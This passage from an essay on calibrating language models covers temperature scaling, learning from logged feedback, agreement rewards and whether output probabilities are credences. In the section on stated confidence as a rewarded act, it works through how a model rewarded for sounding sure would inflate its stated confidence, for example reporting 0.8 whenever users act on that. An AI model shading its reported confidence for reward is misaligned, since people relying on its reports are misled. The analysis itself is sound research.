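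Temperature scaling again reduced ECE more. The supervised version's ECE fell to 0.025 when Gan and colleagues fitted the temperature on questions from all the test groups, and to 0.060 when they fitted it only on questions from the training sources.

Other recent models add little evidence for sampling. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that a policy gradient from sampled answers did not improve calibration, and concludes that exact gradients were better for calibration in its setting. *Chinese Decision* (2026) adds random noise to the logits and rewards each altered distribution with a proper score. It has no comparison run without this reward for its two larger models, so the reward's contribution is unknown.

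Jev's own probabilities are informative but not always calibrated. Gan and colleagues tested it on chains of statements such as "Bert says that Omar tells the truth", where the model has to work out whether the last speaker is honest. Its accuracy fell from 100% with one step to chance with six or more. Its average confidence fell too, but only to 0.61 on the long chains, where 47.6% of its answers were right. Calibration also depends on the form of the question. On one set of tasks in *Typed Decision Models*, asking Jev a yes-or-no question about each option and rescaling the results gave much better calibration than asking it to choose among the options.

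### Learning from logged outcomes

Sampling is necessary when nobody knows the right label. If an office sends a letter to one department, it finds out whether that department was right, but a wrong choice doesn't reveal the correct one. Developers commonly fine-tune the model on the choices that turned out well and discard the rest.

The fault-code example shows why this makes a model overconfident. As calculated earlier, "belt" makes up 65.8% of the confirmed guesses, although its true probability is 50%. Training on those guesses would teach the model the higher number. CAPS also uses the failures, and the probability for "belt" that scores best is still 0.5.

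Yuan tested this on messages from bank customers, each with ten possible categories, and on short texts with six possible emotions. The starting model made the choices in the log, sampling from its own probabilities 90% of the time and picking an option uniformly at random otherwise, so every option had some chance of appearing. The learner's only feedback was whether each choice was right. The table shows the results after 5,000 logged choices.

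| Training | Accuracy, bank | ECE, bank | Accuracy, emotions | ECE, emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 0.063 | 54.0% | 0.251 |
| One temperature | 85.1% | **0.020** | 54.0% | **0.024** |
| Confirmed choices only | 90.5% | 0.078 | 61.5% | 0.256 |
| CAPS with the Brier score | 93.1% | 0.025 | 82.7% | 0.046 |
| All the right labels | **94.6%** | 0.022 | **87.1%** | 0.041 |

CAPS did almost as well as training on the right labels, and its advantage over training on confirmed choices was largest on emotions, where more than half of the logged choices were wrong. The temperature had the lowest ECE in both tests but did not change the model's answers. Keeping the failures matters to someone who accepts only confident answers. On the bank messages, the model trained on confirmed choices gave 91.6% of its answers a probability of at least 0.95, and 94.2% of those were right. In one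 CAPS run, 74.3% of the answers reached that probability, and 98.6% of those were right.

The correctness-minus-probability reward worked as well as CAPS on the bank messages, once Yuan weighted each choice to account for the difference between the current model and the one that made the log. CAPS doesn't need these weights, because the probabilities that score best under it don't depend on how often each option appears in the log.

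CAPS learns to predict the feedback, which can differ from the truth. When Yuan reversed a random 20% of the logged outcomes, the trained model was right 90.7% of the time but had an average confidence of only 0.743. With that many errors in the feedback, its answers would be marked correct 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.907 = 74.4% of the time, so its confidence matched the feedback almost exactly. If the error rate $f$ is known, replacing each probability $p$ with $(p-f)/(1-2f)$ corrects for the errors. This lowered the ECE from 0.164 to 0.051. With 30% of the outcomes reversed, the model memorised the errors when trained to the end, and its accuracy fell to 73.4%, lower than before training. Stopping early, based on held-out logged outcomes, prevented this.

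These results for small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) are encouraging. Yuan generated all the feedback from existing labels and trained on confirmed choices only once per setting. Real feedback often arrives late, is biased towards some kinds of mistakes and has an unknown error rate.

### Rewarding agreement in free text

Scoring is easy when the model chooses from a short list of options, because one forward pass gives the probability of each. With free text, the probability to score is the answer frequency, which no single pass computes. The probability of the sampled response can't replace it because it is too small. A response of 100 tokens might have a probability of $10^{-20}$, and subtracting that from the correctness reward would leave ordinary RLVR.

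Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, use agreement between sampled responses instead. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), draws eight responses to each question, and another language model judges which of them mean the same thing. A right response earns 1 point plus λ times the share of the other responses that agree with it. A wrong response earns λ times the share that disagree with it. During training, λ rises from 0.8 to 1.2. After training, they compute confidence as $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the sampled meanings. This is 1 if all responses agree and 1/4 if they split evenly between four meanings.

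The reward for correctness is essential. Suppose one response is right and the other seven are wrong in different ways. The right response agrees with none of the others, so the agreement term gives it 0 and gives each wrong response the maximum. The Brier reward failed similarly, with unpopular wrong answers earning the most. When Yu and colleagues trained with the agreement term alone, accuracy fell to about 3%.

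Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained on HotpotQA questions without supporting text. The table shows averages over HotpotQA and three other question sets. Rewarding Doubt is another method that trains a model's stated confidence, using the log score.

| Method | ECE, Llama | ECE, Qwen | ECE, Mistral | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.173 | 0.259 | 0.201 | 0.747 | 0.788 | 0.743 |
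| RLVR | 0.186 | 0.258 | 0.206 | 0.767 | 0.782 | 0.748 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.197 | 0.122 | 0.133 | 0.777 | 0.760 | 0.802 |
| RLCR | 0.163 | 0.199 | 0.184 | 0.702 | 0.703 | 0.675 |
| CSR | **0.108** | **0.111** | **0.130** | **0.834** | **0.868** | **0.805** |

CSR's average accuracy was within two percentage points of RLVR's. Its advantage also held in nearly all comparisons with four other ways of computing confidence from the same samples, so that advantage doesn't depend on the entropy formula.

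The comparison with stated confidence is less fair. CSR used 16 samples per question, while the two methods with stated confidence used one answer. RLCR's training also included supporting paragraphs that were missing from the test. For the AUROC, Yu and colleagues counted a question as correct under CSR if at least half of its samples were right. Such a question therefore has at least eight matching samples, which favours a confidence score based on agreement.

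CSR improves calibration in these tests, but its reward is not proper. Suppose λ = 1, answer $m$ has a chance $c_m$ of being right, and the model gives it in a share $P_m$ of its samples. The expected reward is then

$$\sum_m P_m\big[c_m(1+P_m)+(1-c_m)(1-P_m)\big]=1+\sum_m(2c_m-1)P_m^2$$

If an answer has a chance above one half, the best policy always gives it. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the best policy would again assign a probability of 1 to "heads". For the fault code, "belt" has a chance of exactly 0.5 and adds nothing to the reward, while "wire" and "sensor" reduce it, so the best policy always says "belt".

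If every answer has less than a 50% chance of being correct, the best policy gives each answer with a frequency proportional to $1/(1-2c_m)$, where $c_m$ is that answer's chance of being correct. These frequencies don't match the chances either. Suppose one answer has a 40% chance of being correct and the 20 others the model can give are certainly wrong. The best policy gives the first answer 20% of the time and each of the others 4% of the time.

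This reward separates questions the model can probably answer from those it probably can't. On factual questions, where a model often either knows the answer or has little idea, that may be enough to bring confidence close to accuracy. It would work less well on forecasts or diagnoses, where the right confidence is often 60% or 70%.

A small change would make the reward proper when exactly one answer is right. Each sample would receive its correctness minus the share of other samples that give the same answer, right or wrong. That share estimates the answer's frequency, so this is again the correctness-minus-probability reward, and its average update follows half the Brier gradient for the frequencies. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026), which describes another decision model, uses the same principle to learn from sampled choices. It rewards samples for matching the outcome and penalizes any agreement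 among them.

A model that writes text would be right less often if it gave each answer as frequently as that answer is correct. In the fault-code example, it would say "belt" in only half of its responses, and someone who read a single response would get the right part 38% of the time instead of 50%. A decision model avoids this loss of accuracy because the calling program receives all the probabilities and can always choose the largest.

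## Whether any credence reading remains

Training can make a model's probabilities match how often its answers are right, but that alone doesn't make those probabilities credences. A credence is somebody's degree of belief in a proposition, such as that a washing machine has a worn belt. The probability a language model gives the word "belt" could express a belief about the machine, a prediction of what the model will write, or no belief at all.

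### The case against token probabilities

Wagner and Abend defend the sceptical answer. Their argument about the coin applies to any question. Someone who wants to be right gives the most likely answer every time, so the probability of giving an answer needn't match the chance that it is true.

Wagner and Abend therefore object to much of the research on overconfidence, in which researchers usually report a failure of calibration when answer probabilities exceed accuracy. They call this reading a category error because the two numbers were never supposed to match. In one of their examples, two models answer a question about a little-known person's date of birth. Both give the same date, but only the second adds that it isn't sure. An earlier study compared such hedges with the probability of generating the answer and treated a large gap as unnecessary hedging. But if neither model has a better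 candidate, both should give this date every time, and the second model's hedge may still be appropriate.

This argument shows that we should not expect the probabilities to be credences, but they may still be informative. The chat models whose probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones are evidence that they often are. Similarly, a student's writing speed might predict which exam answers are right, though nobody would read it as a probability.

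Wagner and Abend's argument also has an exception. They reject token probabilities "without dedicated training of a separate probability estimator", and a decision model trained with a proper score on its option probabilities is arguably such an estimator. In their ICML conference abstract, *Position*, they make no such exception and call written probabilities "the only theoretically sound method". That claim is too strong, because cross-entropy training on the repair records gives the three faults probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 without the model writing any number.

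Part of Wagner and Abend's case also applies to base models. They cite a 2022 survey of American adults in which about 80% said that the Earth is round, 10% that it is flat and 10% that they weren't sure. If a model reproduced these proportions, one user in ten would get an answer stating with full confidence that the Earth is flat. The 10% would accurately measure opinion, but it would be a terrible credence about the Earth's shape. Wagner and Abend would prefer a single response that describes the split in opinion and the evidence. Token probabilities can therefore fail to be credences about the world even without reward training.

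An early forum discussion suggested instead that a fine-tuned model's probabilities measure how good each continuation is, in some opaque sense of "good". Training does shift probability toward better continuations, but differences in probability don't match differences in goodness. If one fault has a 50% chance of being correct and another 49%, they are almost equally good answers, yet the plain reward objective is highest when the model gives the first probability 1 and the second 0. Success estimates from log-ratios come closer to measuring goodness, but they require a second model for comparison.

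### Predictions of the model's own next act

One could still call the probabilities credences by changing the proposition they are about. A probability of 0.7 for "belt" would then be the model's confidence that it is about to write "belt". Sampling at a temperature of 1 makes the model write "belt" in 70% of such cases.

Philosophers have long argued about whether a person can have such a credence while still deciding what to do. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) traces the difficulty to Frank Ramsey, who gave the first systematic account of degrees of belief in 1926. Ramsey took a degree of belief to be the extent to which someone is prepared to act on the belief, and he measured it with bets. Someone who will pay at most $70 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains has a credence of 0.7 in rain.

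Now suppose the ticket pays $100 if the buyer has toast for breakfast, and the seller offers it while the buyer is choosing breakfast. The buyer can order toast and collect the $100. Someone who dislikes toast enough to pay $5 to avoid it would still pay up to $95 for the ticket. That maximum price measures how much the buyer dislikes toast and gives no information about how likely the buyer had thought toast was.

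Wolfgang Spohn concluded that nobody has probabilities for the acts they are choosing among. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs his argument with numbers. An agent values act B more than act A by 4 units. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 has a net gain of 5, so it is worth betting on A and then doing A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 offers the same odds, but its gain of 2 is too small. If the agent had a probability for A, that probability would determine which odds were acceptable, whatever the size of the bet.

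Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Someone who prefers A to B and can choose either should be willing to pay up to the full stake for a bet on A, because they can make sure they win. If betting rates are probabilities, this person is already certain that they will choose A, so B was not a real option, and a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi allows credences about one's acts at other times. He also concedes that a deliberating agent could assign probabilities to the options without contradiction, as long as they play no part in evaluating bets, but he calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon".

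Rabinowicz replies that these arguments only discredit bets as a way to measure such probabilities. If the offer of a bet changes what somebody will do, the bet can't measure how likely they thought the act was, but they may still have thought it likely or unlikely. He adds that these probabilities could help people deliberate, because it makes sense to spend little time on an unattractive option they are very unlikely to choose.

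Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, also rejects the ban. In one of his examples, someone thinks in advance that there is a 50% chance they will choose red wine with dinner. It would be odd if this credence vanished when the person began to choose and came back afterwards, especially as people usually have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, answer that people often suspend their credences while working out what to think. A detective who was 75% sure at noon that the butler was guilty, and has been considering new evidence since, may have no settled credence until reaching a conclusion.

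Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, holds that deliberating agents can believe what they like about their own acts, because these beliefs are so closely tied to what causes the acts. But he agrees with Levi that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. Liu and Price conclude that much of the dispute is over terminology, since Joyce counts a partly formed intention as a kind of belief and Ramsey's followers don't.

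A language model's output probabilities look more like an intention than a belief. Liu and Price imagine an agent that acts by tossing an internal coin and can form a belief about the toss at the same time. The belief is separate from the coin's bias, so it can be wrong. In a language model, the softmax output corresponds to the coin's bias, because the generating program samples from it. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities would match the frequencies of the sampled tokens even in a network with random weights, so the predictability of RLHF models' own text is not evidence of self-knowledge.

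The match between a word's probability and how often it appears also disappears when someone changes the sampling settings. If there are two possible words and the network gives one a probability of 0.7, that word appears 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and every time under greedy decoding. The network's output is the same in all three cases, so if it were a credence about which word the model will produce next, changing a setting outside the network would make it false.

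Scoring wouldn't turn these numbers into honest predictions, because a proper score assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose that an event happens with exactly the probability $p$ that the forecaster announces. The expected Brier penalty is then

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

This penalty is 0.21 at $p$ = 0.7 and zero at 0 or 1, so the forecaster does best by becoming completely predictable. The same is true of Levi's bettor, who pays the full stake and then wins the bet by choosing A, and of the models that were rewarded with their own log-probabilities.

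A model can make a real prediction about itself by writing, before any reasoning, that seven in ten of its attempts will end in answer A. Anyone can test this by sampling. The prediction resembles a person's credence about a future act, which Ramsey and Levi both allow, but it concerns how often the model will give answer A, not whether A is correct. After four steps of the training described earlier, the fault-code model could correctly predict that it would say "belt" 92% of the time, while the chance of a worn belt would still be 50%.

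### Whether there are credences to measure

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers generally mean it literally when they say a model is 75% confident in a claim. Such statements can't be shorthand for next-token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence about many subjects besides which token comes next. The statements also can't refer only to useful numbers extracted from a model. Many of the researchers want to build honest models, and some of them warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model could have a confidence of its own that the imitation doesn't reflect.

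The literal claim could still be false. Keeling and Street take it to be about mental states of the kind people have, which help cause behaviour. The most promising argument for such states is that they would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has internal degrees of confidence about where things are. Keeling and Street find this plausible but inconclusive, since statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability.

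They reach a similar conclusion about probes, which are small networks that predict from a model's hidden states whether a sentence is true. Probes do better than chance, so the hidden states contain information about truth. But those states might not be beliefs. A probe could succeed by detecting desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. Even a belief-like state might only sort claims into true and false, without assigning them degrees of confidence.

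Another problem is how to measure a model's confidence from its output probabilities. Suppose someone asks a model whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.40, "yes" or "sure" with 0.20, "No" with 0.20, "probably" with 0.12 and something irrelevant with 0.08. The model's confidence is 0.40 if only "Yes" counts and 0.60 if its synonyms count too. It is 0.75 if one divides the total for the yes answers by the total for the yes and no answers. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last one ignores "probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine the meaning of "probably" with its 12% chance of appearing. Rewording the question can also change all these numbers, although the proposition is the same.

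Keeling and Street are more open to repeated sampling, in which 95 answers of "David Fincher" out of 100 would suggest a confidence of about 95%. The result depends on the temperature and on whether the program excludes unlikely tokens. They suggest using a temperature of 1 with no exclusions, because the probabilities are then the estimates the model learned in training as its mistaken predictions were corrected. They say that even at this setting, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should track a credence.

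Keeling and Street discuss models trained to predict text and say almost nothing about reward training. RLVR undermines this defence of a temperature of 1 because its updates reinforce answers that earned a reward, so the probabilities at that setting no longer result from correcting predictions. If we took the sampling method literally, we would conclude that the fault-code model had become much more confident, even though no evidence about the machine explains the change.

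Reward training also makes it harder to infer a credence from behaviour. A model that is rewarded only for right answers should say "belt" every time whether its credence is 0.5 or 0.99, so its answers don't show which credence it has. A choice reveals a degree of belief only if it depends on that degree. The choice to answer or abstain does depend on it in the quiz described by Tan and colleagues, where the penalty for wrong answers can be adjusted. A model with a credence of 0.5 should answer when the penalty is 0.67 points and abstain when it is 1.5. The penalty at which the model stops answering would measure its credence much as Ramsey's method does.

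A behaviourist defines credences as the numbers that make sense of an agent's choices, so a consistent set of such switching points would be most of what a model needs to have credences. Keeling and Street note that the researchers they discuss don't offer evidence of this kind. Their own view also requires finding an internal state that causes the switching. Reward training could leave such a state intact. Ni and colleagues applied a small network to hidden states after GRPO, and it extracted information about correctness that the token probabilities didn't show. It is unknown whether the model itself uses this information when selecting its output.

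### A stated confidence as a rewarded act

A written confidence avoids several of these problems because it refers to a claim instead of a word, and no one has to add up the probabilities of synonyms. But training with a scoring rule rewards the model for writing "0.7", just as RLVR rewards it for writing "belt". If the reward means that the probability of "belt" is no longer a sign of belief, the same might seem true of the written "0.7".

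Wagner and Abend answer that if someone asks for a probability, "reporting the probability is the accurate action". A weather forecaster paid by the Brier score is also rewarded for what they report, but this doesn't make the forecast worse, because the forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting their real estimate. Rewards are therefore not a problem in themselves. It matters which rewards depend on the reported probability and which event is used to score it.

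Suppose that a model trained with RLCR also gets a bonus of 0.2 times its stated confidence $q$, perhaps because a reward model prefers responses that sound sure. If the answer's true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward becomes

$$p^2-(q-p)^2+0.2\,q$$

which is highest at $q=p+0.1$ as long as that is no more than 1. Every report up to that limit is 0.1 too high, and anyone who knew about the bonus could subtract it. A bonus with a threshold does more damage. Suppose users act on an answer only if its stated confidence is at least 0.8, and the model earns an extra 0.04 when they do. Raising a report from $p$ to 0.8 costs $(0.8-p)^2$, which is less than 0.04 whenever $p$ is between 0.6 and 0.8. The best policy then writes "0.8" in all of these cases, and no correction can tell them apart afterwards. Both bonuses are small next to the reward of 1 for a right answer.

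Marking errors can also distort the reported confidence, because a proper score rewards the model for forecasting whether its answer will be marked right, not whether it is true. RLCR's training on HotpotQA counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference wording. If an answer has a 90% chance of being true, and true answers of this kind match the wording 70% of the time, the best confidence to report is 0.63. Yuan's experiment with reversed feedback produced this sort of gap in a decision model. A shared misconception among human graders would be worse. If they mark a false answer as right 80% of the time, the model gets the highest expected reward by giving that answer with a confidence of 0.8.

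The argument for honest reporting guarantees nothing outside the training tasks, because no score was applied there. On such tasks the RLCR model was much less well calibrated, and its confidences in competing answers often added up to more than 1. Numbers like that can't be a rational agent's betting rates. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 and 0.5 to two answers that can't both be true. Someone could sell it a ticket on each answer for $0.70 and $0.50, with each ticket paying $1 if its answer is true. The seller would collect $1.20 and never pay out more than $1. However, the calibration that Chandak and colleagues' model learned from forecasting news did carry over to other kinds of questions.

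Wagner and Abend concede that the probabilities models write are often poorly calibrated, but they blame the models' knowledge and reasoning rather than the objective. That is fair when the training includes a proper score. Ordinary RLVR doesn't reward writing one probability over another, so poor calibration may reflect the lack of a proper score as well as gaps in the model's knowledge.

### The form of the objective

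These cases suggest that whether a number can be read as a forecast depends on whether giving the true chances best satisfies the training objective, not on reinforcement learning as such. Next-token training optimises a score too. One could even describe it in the language of reinforcement learning, with the whole distribution over next tokens as the action and the log-probability of the token that came next as the reward.

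For the fault-code example, the table compares the numbers for "belt" that each kind of training leads to when carried to its end point. The true chance is 0.50.

| Training | Reinforcement learning? | Number for "belt" |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the repair records | No | 0.50 |
| Cross-entropy on experts' best guesses | No | 1.00 |
| Cross-entropy on guesses that a mechanic confirmed | No | 0.66 |
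| Reward for a right answer | Yes | 1.00 |
| Correctness minus the Brier score of a written confidence | Yes | 0.50 |
| Correctness minus the answer's probability | Yes | 0.50 |

Two of the three methods that use reinforcement learning give the true chance, compared with only one of the three that don't. So the claim is correct that reinforcement learning isn't the dividing line. But the form of the score isn't enough to draw that line either, because all three cross-entropy methods apply the same proper score to different things. Training on best guesses teaches the model to forecast what an expert would say, and training on confirmed guesses teaches it to forecast which guesses survive the selection.

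The last row complicates the claim further, because that method reaches 0.50 only if its updates treat the subtracted probability as a constant. More accurately, training makes a number a forecast of an event if training stops changing the number only when it equals the event's chance, and if the number does not influence the event. By this standard, a written confidence or a decision model's option probability can be a forecast after reinforcement learning, while a base model's token probability is a forecast only of text.

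This does not yet show that the model has beliefs. A printed table of past repairs, with 50% beside "belt", 30% beside "wire" and 20% beside "sensor", would get the best possible score on machines with this fault code, but nobody thinks the table believes anything. Optimising a proper score might likewise produce a model that gives excellent probabilities without believing anything. Keeling and Street's distinction between measuring a credence and eliciting a calibrated number allows for this possibility. The objection applies equally to pretraining, so it does not support the idea that base models have beliefs which reward training then removes.

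The usual reply comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Keeling and Street treat functionalism as the simplest account of how a machine could have credences. The table's 20% has no effect on anything else the table does, whereas a person's credence affects many decisions and changes with evidence. Suppose a model also has to decide which spare parts a mechanic should carry. Each part costs $12 to bring, and leaving behind the one that is needed costs $50 for a second visit. A part is worth bringing if the chance it is needed is above 24%, so the model should choose the belt and the wire and leave the sensor.

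Then the model receives a note that someone has checked the wiring and found it sound. The chances are now 0.5/0.7, or 71%, for the belt and 0.2/0.7, or 29%, for the sensor. The model should now send the sensor as well, although the note isn't about the sensor. A model that wrote 0.29 and added the sensor to the parts list would be using the number much as a person uses a credence, whereas leaving the sensor off would mean it had learned to produce a good forecast without acting on it.

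Someone who takes credences to be inner causes could still object that training might have produced the written number and the parts list by separate mechanisms that happen to agree. Better evidence would come from changing a single internal state and seeing whether the number, the parts list and the willingness to answer all shift together. Most experiments on scored confidence check only whether the numbers match the outcomes, and a good enough lookup table would also pass that test.
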